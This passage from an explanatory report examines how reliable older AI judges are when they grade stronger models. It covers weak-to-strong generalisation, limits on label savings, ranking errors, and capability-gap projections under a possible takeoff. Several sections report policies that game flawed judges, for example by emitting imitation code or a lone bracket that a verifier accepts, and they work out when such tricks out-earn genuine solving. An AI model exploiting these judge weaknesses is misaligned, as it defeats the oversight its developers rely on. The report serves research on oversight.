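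A developer that relies on inability alone to decide which judges to trust never gets a stronger judge. The damage then keeps growing if the gap account is right, but stays the same under the judge account as long as the tasks don't change.

In practice, the accounts overlap, because a judge's ability depends partly on whose answers it grades. Wang paired four judges with both policies, and each judge had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers. The 3B Qwen judge's AUC, for example, fell from 0.844 to 0.808. Developers also give stronger policies harder tasks. Anyone making a projection from the judge's ability would therefore have to measure that ability on the new policy's answers to the new tasks, and the measurement would partly reflect the gap.

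### When the policy outgrows its judge

The policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment became better at maths than its judge before its performance began to decline. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a strong model outperforms the weaker model whose labels it was trained on.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, carried out the original experiments at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

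(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the gap. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like a judge's, models trained on a weaker model's labels usually recovered only about 10%.

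More recent methods have recovered much more in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. A team of nine Claude agents then recovered 97% in five days, with small models as supervisor and student. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

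Weak models can also help train stronger ones on reasoning and multi-step tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports that strong models trained on records of a weak model's actions consistently outperformed the weak model in interactive environments. In *ExpRL* (2026), training with a 4B judge improved an 8B policy on every single-attempt test. But the judge had correct reference answers, and its rewards were less reliable without them.

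A weak supervisor helps most when the student already has the relevant ability and only needs to be shown which task to do. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave some training problems wrong answer keys. Qwen models that had already had extensive maths training could still learn maths from rewards based on these keys. Llama models learned much less once half or more of the keys were wrong, even though their training rewards stayed high, which suggests that they were memorising the wrong answers. A Llama model that was first trained on written-out reasoning could also learn from the noisy rewards.

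The student's accuracy also depends on the kind of errors the judge makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, in a simplified class of learners, a student learns the supervisor's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Random slips are hard to learn because they follow no pattern, but a judge is likely to make errors that are easy to learn, such as consistently preferring confident, well-formatted answers.

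With more training, a student eventually copies more of its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point required correct labels. The theoretical model in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly predicts early improvement followed by a limit set by the supervisor's bias.

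Weak-to-strong results also apply only partly to judges. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor labelled a fixed set of examples, so the student could not steer training towards examples that the supervisor got wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the answers that the judge grades, and each reward influences what it writes next. An older judge may therefore be safer for labelling a fixed set of answers than for rewarding answers throughout a long training run, although training on a fixed set would give the policy fewer chances to discover better answers of its own.

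## When a weak judge stops being useful

An older judge can be too inaccurate for one job and still be good enough for another. A developer might use it to estimate how often a policy is right, to decide which of two policies is better, to find a few dangerous transcripts among thousands, or to supply rewards in training. The point at which the judge stops being useful is different for each use, and it usually depends on the policy as well as the judge.

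### Measuring a policy's score

A judge's raw verdicts give a biased estimate of the share of a policy's answers that are correct, but a developer can correct it by having people grade a small random sample. If the judge accepts 75% of all answers, and accepts 5 percentage points more of the sample than the human graders do, the corrected estimate is 70%. Such corrections, called debiasing, still need human labels, so the judge is useful only to the extent that it reduces the number needed.

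Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the policy, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

To see where the limit comes from, let *s* be an answer's true score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and *z* the judge's score. An estimate from *n* human labels alone has variance Var(*s*)/*n*. With a nearly unlimited supply of verdicts, the developer also knows the judge's average score almost exactly. It can therefore see whether the judge scored the human-labelled sample unusually high or low, and adjust the estimate by *λ* times the difference. The variance becomes

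(Var(*s*) − 2*λ* Cov(*s*, *z*) + *λ*² Var(*z*)) / *n*

The variance of the estimate is smallest when *λ* = Cov(*s*, *z*)/Var(*z*). It then equals (1 − *ρ*²)Var(*s*)/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two scores. Each human label is then worth 1/(1 − *ρ*²) labels without a judge, so the share of labels saved is *ρ*². Cutting the number of labels by a factor of 2 takes a correlation of about 0.71 (*ρ*² = 1/2), and a factor of 10 takes about 0.95. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method does better when samples are random and scores are right-or-wrong.

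A judge that makes as many mistakes as the policy can't get *ρ*² above one half. Suppose the policy gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and the judge misgrades 10. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers and also flags 10 correct ones. Half of its flags are false, so *ρ*² is 0.44 and the developer needs 56 human labels instead of 100.

Dorner and colleagues also give a more general limit. If the judge makes *ε* times as many mistakes as the policy, where *ε* is at most 1, each human label used with the judge is worth at most 2/*ε* labels used without it. To use a tenth of the labels, a developer therefore needs a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the policy. An older judge is unlikely to be that good when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The limit doesn't apply to tasks that are much easier to judge than to do.

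In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On yes-or-no questions, if the policy is right whenever the judge is, the limit falls to 1.125, a saving of 11%.

### Ranking models

A developer that only wants to know which model is better doesn't need exact scores, because a judge that overrates every model by 5 points still ranks them correctly. The ranking can change when the judge's bias differs between models, and Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge can even reverse the ranking.

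Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 70 right, and marks other models against its own answers. Model A gets the same 70 right plus 10 more, and model B gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that is wrong on the same question as the judge gives the same answer, and the judge marks it correct.

| Model | Truly correct | Correct according to the judge |
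|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 90 |
| B | 90 | 80 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 70 |

Every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong costs the model a point, so the best model comes last.

To illustrate this on MMLU, the researchers made improved versions of Claude Sonnet's answers by correcting some of the mistakes. GPT-4, which was 84% accurate, got the ranking of these versions badly wrong. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B judged the ten leading models on a public leaderboard. Despite being 79% accurate, it changed their order a great deal, though it didn't fully reverse it.

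Judges that assess answers without a key can make the same kind of mistake. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that judges tend to work out their own solution and compare the policy's answer with it. When judges rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39% of their explanations contained a mistake in the judge's own solution.

If a developer knows only that the judge grades a share *r* of each model's answers correctly, the bias in each model's score could be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. The judge is then certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). If the judge is correct on 95% of answers, that is 10 percentage points, while leading models often differ by only a few.

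This is a worst case, and the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random. It ranked models almost perfectly. A developer therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy alone whether its rankings are reliable.

### Finding rare errors

When a developer wants to find individual bad answers, the usefulness of the judge depends on how many there are. Suppose a judge catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

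0.8*w* / (0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*))

The table applies this to 10,000 answers. The last column gives *ρ*², the share of human labels the judge would save in measuring the policy's score.

| Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Flags that are correct | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 | 1,200 | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 50% | 26% |
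| 5% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% | 10% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% | 2% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row, but most of its flags become false alarms as the policy improves. If the developer discarded every flagged answer from the best policy, it would lose 1,980 good answers to remove 80 bad ones, and 20 bad ones would remain.

The cut-off depends on how many flags people can afford to read for each error they find. If that number is *k*, and the judge catches a share *C* of wrong answers, it can wrongly flag at most

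(*k* − 1)*Cw*/(1 − *w*)

of the right ones. For a judge that catches 80% of errors and a policy that is wrong 1% of the time, reading ten flags per error allows a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. If half of all flags must be correct, the limit is 0.8%.

With the 20% false-alarm rate, the judge would be useless as an automatic filter, but it would still make a manual search for errors about four times as efficient when 1% of answers are wrong. People would have to read about 100 random answers to find an error, but only about 26 flagged ones.

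### Rewarding answers in training

In training, a judge's most damaging mistake is to reward a wrong answer. Researchers call this a false positive, but when a judge is looking for errors, a false positive is a right answer that it flags as wrong.

Training can tolerate many mistakes by the judge if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models a policy trained with GRPO on rewards from a judge that makes random mistakes. The result depends on Youden's index, *J*, the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *J* is positive, the policy reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect judge, but more slowly, taking about twice as many steps when *J* = 0.5. If *J* is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if *J* is negative, the policy gets worse. The outcome also changed at *J* = 0 in experiments with a small model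 on Python tasks, with artificial errors added to the rewards.

By this standard, a judge that accepted 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones would be slow but usable. But real judges tend to repeat the same mistakes, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models on sums with long decimals. With correct rewards, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this improvement, as did consistently rejecting some right answers. In an extreme case where the checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

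A checker that consistently accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, it was accepting nearly everything by about step 50 of training, and the model stopped improving. When it instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

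A checker's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed the models. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer gave fewer false positives at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely rescued runs that had stopped improving, but the researchers had to use it at every second step to prevent a collapse.

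A simple calculation shows why the tolerable false-positive rate is lower in training. In an evaluation, a judge that accepts 5% of wrong answers raises the score by less than 5 points. In training, the policy may learn to write only the kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepts. Suppose the policy gets a share *c* of its attempts at a problem right, and the judge accepts a share *R* of right answers and *W* of ordinary wrong ones. An ordinary attempt earns an average reward of

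*cR* + (1 − *c*)*W*

A trick earns more reward than trying to solve the problem if the judge accepts it more often than this cut-off. With *R* = 90% and *W* = 5%, the cut-off is 31% if the policy solves the problem 30% of the time, and 7% if it solves the problem only 2% of the time. The specialised verifier that Lyu and colleagues tested accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems, which would be far above the cut-off for any hard problem.

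A developer using a judge for training should check how often it accepts the worst kind of answer the policy is likely to produce. The judge's average acceptance rate for ordinary wrong answers is a poor guide to this.

### Correcting for known error rates

The factor-of-two limit on label savings assumes that the developer has to learn about the judge's errors from its human labels for the new policy. If it already knew the error rates, even a poor judge could be very useful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the rates at which the judge recognises right and wrong answers. For a judge that flags a share *C* of wrong answers and *F* of right ones, it is equivalent to

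true share wrong = (share flagged − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

If the judge with *C* = 80% and *F* = 20% flags 23% of answers, 5% of all answers are wrong. With 100,000 verdicts, the margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points. A developer would need about 9,700 human labels to get the same precision from human labels only.

The developer usually has to estimate *C* and *F*, and its conclusions have to allow for errors in those estimates. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test of whether a policy's failure rate is below a chosen limit. People label a small sample to estimate the judge's error rates, and the test is stricter when there are fewer labels. With enough labels, the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model stays close to a chosen level, such as 5%, even if the judge is poor.

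A valid test that uses a weak judge can still be worse than one that uses only human labels. Suppose the policy's true failure rate is 1%, the limit is 5%, and the developer has 1,000 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the same judge. To pass, the policy needs a flagged share below about 20.7%. Its expected share is 20.6%, so it passes only about half the time. If the developer used only the human labels, the policy would almost always pass.

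Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition for a judge to improve on human labels alone. With a limit of 5% and a true failure rate of 3%, a judge that catches 80% of failures meets the condition only if it wrongly flags at most about 0.5% of good answers. A judge that catches 95% of failures can wrongly flag up to about 2.3%.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, make better use of a small human sample by ruling out implausible judge error rates. Their method estimates the policy's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, which it keeps within ranges based on the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but were far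 smaller than the gain from knowing the error rates exactly.

### Whether error rates carry over to a new policy

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that the standard correction assumes a judge's error rates are constant, but the evidence suggests that they often change from one policy to the next. A developer could avoid much of this work by reusing the error rates measured on one policy, but the correction could then be wrong for the next.

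Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers. A Qwen2.5 72B judge rejected 68% of wrong maths answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3 32B. Nearly all judges missed more wrong answers when the model being judged was stronger. Strong models' mistakes were harder to notice because the models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, whereas weak models often contradicted themselves.

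Such a change would ruin the correction. Suppose the developer measured the 68% catch rate on an older policy, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of right answers from any policy (an invented figure). If the new policy is wrong 20% of the time and the judge catches only 17% of its errors, the judge flags 11.4% of answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 2.4%, about an eighth of the true 20%.

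Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the same judge error rates are used to correct two models' scores. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting with shared error rates widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (*J* = 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (*J* = 0.38). The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates.

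The correction also failed on maths questions, where it looked safe because the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's *J* did not differ significantly between them. The raw verdicts put Gemma 4.6 points behind, and the correction widened the gap to 8.9. A different method, which used separate human labels for each model, reduced the error to about 1 point in maths. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

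Fiedler accepts that developers can reuse error rates once they have shown them to be stable for a particular judge and set of models. A new flagship model would be outside that set, so its developer would first need people to label some of its answers. The factor-of-two limit would apply again if the judge were no more accurate than the new model.

### Choosing which answers people read

A weak judge can also help developers choose which answers people should rate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which the judge rates every answer and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of answer where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) similarly uses a cheap judge to decide when an expensive rating is worth its price. Because the developer sets each answer's chance of being rated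 by a person, it can weight the human ratings to get an unbiased result even if the judge is poor.

If 1% of answers are wrong, the judge that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of right answers saves only 2% of human labels when people read a random sample. It saves about 36% when half the sample comes from flagged answers and half from unflagged ones, which is the best split for measuring the failure rate. A sample of 500 would then contain about ten errors instead of five.

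Dorner and colleagues' limit assumes random sampling, so choosing answers carefully could in principle exceed it. They calculated the savings separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the savings factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

### Tasks that need no judge

For some tasks, a developer can replace the judge with an automatic check, such as a test suite for a program. The age of the newest trusted judge then doesn't matter, but automatic checks make mistakes too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the examined tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A test suite that misses a bug misses it every time, and this kind of consistent error did lasting damage in the arithmetic experiments.

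Zhang measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 tasks with two different sets of tests. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a separate set of about 100 per task. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.2 points better on new tasks, a difference that could have been due to chance. Yet among the rewards given under the original tests that would not have been given under the larger set, about 48% went to programs with real bugs.

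The wrong programs looked like honest attempts. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds, and their share did not grow during training. The model apparently found no simple trick that worked across tasks, which may explain why the damage was so small. Two other small models gave similar results. A much stronger model might find such a trick in a longer run, so these experiments don't show that weak tests are safe for training frontier models.

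## How takeoff speed changes the projected lag

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up because AI does much of the AI research. If models are verified in parallel and verification takes as long as before, a takeoff widens the capability gap between the newest trusted judge and frontier models without making that judge any older. Projecting the gap therefore requires estimating how fast models are improving now and whether that rate will rise.

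### How fast models are improving

From April 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 90% faster than before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, a rise of about 17 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain, and the range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4.

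Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the scores that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic fitted trends that change slope at a chosen model. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the slope changes at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6.

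The steepest slope depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's graph, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in early February and Mythos Preview about 161 in early April, a gain of 8 points in two months, or 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have been 32 points a year. If it had done so a month earlier, the gain would have been 96 points a year. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about what the old trend predicted. Anthropic said it didn't know whether the faster growth would continue.

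METR made a later estimate, using more models, when it assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in autumn 2026. It estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the current trend at about 29 points a year, almost the same as the lower of Anthropic's two estimates from April.

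Time horizons are a second measure. In January 2026, METR estimated that they had doubled every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, and every 196.5 days over the whole period it had studied. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

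### What six months of lag means at each rate

The table assumes steady growth and multiplies each of Anthropic's three estimates by a six-month lag. Its last column gives the longest verification time that keeps the gap within 10 points, a cut-off invented for this example.

| Growth rate | Gap with a six-month lag | Longest verification time for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 points a year (before the change) | 8 points | 7.7 months |
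| 28.8 points a year (change at Opus 4.5) | 14 points | 4.2 months |
| 67.4 points a year (change at Opus 4.6) | 34 points | 1.8 months |

The calculation ignores the wait between releases. The rough estimate based on METR's reviews included that wait and put the lag at 5 to 7.5 months. A lag of that length produces a gap of 6 to 10 points at the old growth rate, just within the 10-point limit, and 12 to 18 points at 28.8 points a year. A developer whose verification was fast enough to meet the limit in mid-2025 could therefore have exceeded it a year later, even if its testers were no slower.

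METR's estimate is uncertain, so the gap is too. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year and growth is now 1.5 to 2.8 times that rate, a six-month lag produces a gap of 12 to 22 points.

When time horizons double every 4.3 months, a policy six months ahead of its judge can complete tasks 2.6 times as long as the judge can. But METR measured that doubling time before most of the models in Anthropic's faster trend existed. If growth in time horizons had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, which nobody has shown, they would double every 2.3 months and the ratio would be about 6.

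These figures can't be converted into lost grading accuracy using the main experiments with weaker judges, because those experiments measured ability in other ways, such as Chatbot Arena ratings or time horizons, rather than in index points. To estimate how many more wrong grades a 14-point gap would cause, a developer would have to test judges with different index scores on the same answers, probably separately for each kind of task.

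### The gap between internal and public models

A company's strongest model is often unreleased. METR's assessment included several unreleased Anthropic models. One of them, Model 4, finished training in September or October 2026 and scored 178.6 on the AECI, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The best public model in the comparison, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5.

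The 4.1-point gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 represents about seven weeks of progress at 29 points a year. The gap may have changed when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a few days after METR published its assessment. dprkay calculates that two of the internal models are only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, ahead of public models with the same dates in METR's data. Each pair may be two versions of the same underlying model.

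These points should be added to the gap only if the lag was measured from the newest public model, because a gap based on the newest internal model already includes them. A developer grading its internal model with a judge six months older than the newest public model has a gap of about 18.5 points instead of 14.4. To keep that gap within 10 points, the judge could be at most two and a half months older than the public model.

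The difference also matters to outsiders who use public models as judges, because they can't switch to a newer judge until the company releases one. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that holding a model back for safety tests widens the gap between public and internal models if the company keeps developing stronger ones in the meantime.

### A jump, a steeper slope or a curve

The past year's faster progress could continue in several ways, and each would affect judges differently.

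If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, the jump was about 5.4 points, because the actual gain in the two months after Opus 4.6 was 8 points and the old growth rate would have produced about 2.6. With six months of verification, the gap would rise at once from about 8 points to 13, stay there until the first model from after the jump became trusted, and then return to 8.

If growth instead rose permanently to 28.8 points a year, the gap would climb to 14.4 points over six months and remain there. A developer that measured the gap just before the end of those six months would find nearly the same figure whether the rise was temporary or permanent. Six months later, the gap would have returned to its old size only if the rise was temporary.

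Model 4's score provides a rough check, assuming that Anthropic hasn't changed its scale since April. Starting from Mythos Preview's 161 points, growth at the old rate would have led to a score of about 169 by early October, growth of 28.8 points a year to about 175, and growth of 67.4 points a year to about 195. Model 4 scored 178.6, which is closest to 175, so a jump alone doesn't explain the data well.

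Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion from METR's graph. A single jump at Mythos could explain the public models but not the internal ones. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well, but warns that the error bars are very large.

In a takeoff, the growth rate itself would keep rising. The simplest version is a steady increase, where capability after *t* years is

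*at* + *bt*²/2

Here *a* is the growth rate at the start and *b* is how much that rate rises each year. The newest trusted judge has the capability of the best model *V* years earlier. Subtracting the judge's capability from the policy's gives a gap of

*aV* + *bV*(*t* − *V*/2)

The first term is the constant gap from steady growth. The second increases with *t*, so the gap widens by *bV* points a year even though the judge is always the same age.

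For example, suppose growth starts at 30 points a year and speeds up steadily, reaching 60 points a year after one year and 90 after two. If verification takes six months, the gap is about 19 points after six months, 26 after one year and 41 after two. To hold the gap at 15 points, where steady growth would have kept it, the developer would have to cut verification to 3.2 months by the end of the first year and 2.1 months by the end of the second.

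The kind of growth under way is difficult to identify early. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits seven shapes to past scores, including a straight line, a line with a break, a quadratic like the one above and an exponential. Over a short period, a gentle curve and a line with one break can fit almost equally well. But the gap keeps widening under the curve, while it settles at a new level after a break.

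### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

METR's assessment is the most direct evidence that a takeoff may have begun. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

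Projections depend as much on the cause of the acceleration as on its rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

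A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
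2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when progress is faster, so the required increase grows over time. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a productivity gain of about twelve times from internal models. That is close to this guess, though people often misjudge their own productivity.

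The third step complicates the "steady growth" rows in the table above. If AI assistance is the main reason for growth of 29 points a year, then without further improvements in that assistance, growth would gradually fall back. It would rise further if the assistance improved faster than ideas became harder to find. The rows assume that growth continues at exactly today's rate, which simplifies the arithmetic but would require the two effects to balance.

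Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect growth to rise. They estimate from METR's report that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, made less than three months earlier, gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

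Their methods give somewhat different dates:

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speedup that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
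| Growth in self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods draw on the same METR report or on Anthropic's own figures. The first date also becomes later when the model has to match a smaller speedup of 1.2 times in May. These forecasts change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought forward a forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50% chance of a greater milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, before 2029.

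Automating research wouldn't necessarily cause a runaway takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research work, this work increases the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The recent speedup is strong evidence that better models do more research work. It is less certain that this work increases the total research effort, because researchers may eventually have plenty of labour but too few computers to test their ideas. Davidson thinks the evidence rules out a bottleneck that would prevent even a doubling of progress, but not one that appears later.

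Economists have also modelled this loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, discusses a paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If it is, the gap between trusted judges and frontier models would keep widening instead of widening only once.

### Reasons to doubt a takeoff

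The acceleration may have happened because Anthropic gained from large-scale training of reasoning models later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still active after METR's assessment, points out that frontier progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, when it sped up by a similar factor. If this explanation is right, growth at Anthropic would stay near its new rate instead of continuing to rise, and the six-month gap would settle at about 14 points.

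This would also help explain why two measurements appear to conflict. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026, although Anthropic's tests did. If one company is catching up with another, its own scores rise faster, but the best score across all companies may keep rising at the same rate. METR also found a smaller speedup, of 1.4 times, when it included models from all developers. It gave two possible reasons for this. Its data may understate the performance of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

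IFP accepts that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but thinks it is much less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. Full automation might only sustain the current trend. IFP also cites a simple METR model from February 2026 that projects 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, several years later than Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman researcher. However, the model predates most of this year's evidence.

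Progress could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to companies putting a larger share of their computing power into reinforcement learning. They can't keep multiplying that share once it is large, so the doubling time might return to seven months in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update shows continued exponential growth, which is some evidence against a slowdown so far, but the prediction also covers 2027.

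A different objection concerns what the indices measure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that AI is increasingly better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. METR's November tests support their first claim. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

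*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

These results complicate the projection for judges in particular, because judges grade arguments, and index scores may be rising much faster than the ability to grade work that has no clear answer. If so, an older judge would be only slightly less accurate than a newer one, even if their index scores were far apart. But if policies were also getting better at producing persuasive mistakes, both judges would miss more of them, much as in the Backdoor Code game.

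### Slow, current and fast growth

The scenarios below run to December 2027 and assume that the developer verifies all its models in parallel. They show what would follow from each growth rate and are not forecasts.

- **Slow:** growth returns to 15.5 points a year soon enough for the judge and the policy both to come from the slower period. This could happen if reinforcement learning stopped providing extra gains and AI assistance didn't replace them.
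- **Current:** growth stays at 28.8 points a year. This fits a lasting one-time speedup, or AI assistance that improves just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.
- **Fast:** growth starts at 28.8 points a year in December 2026 and rises steadily to 67.4 a year later. The final figure is Anthropic's steepest estimate from April, used here as an example of what compounding might produce.

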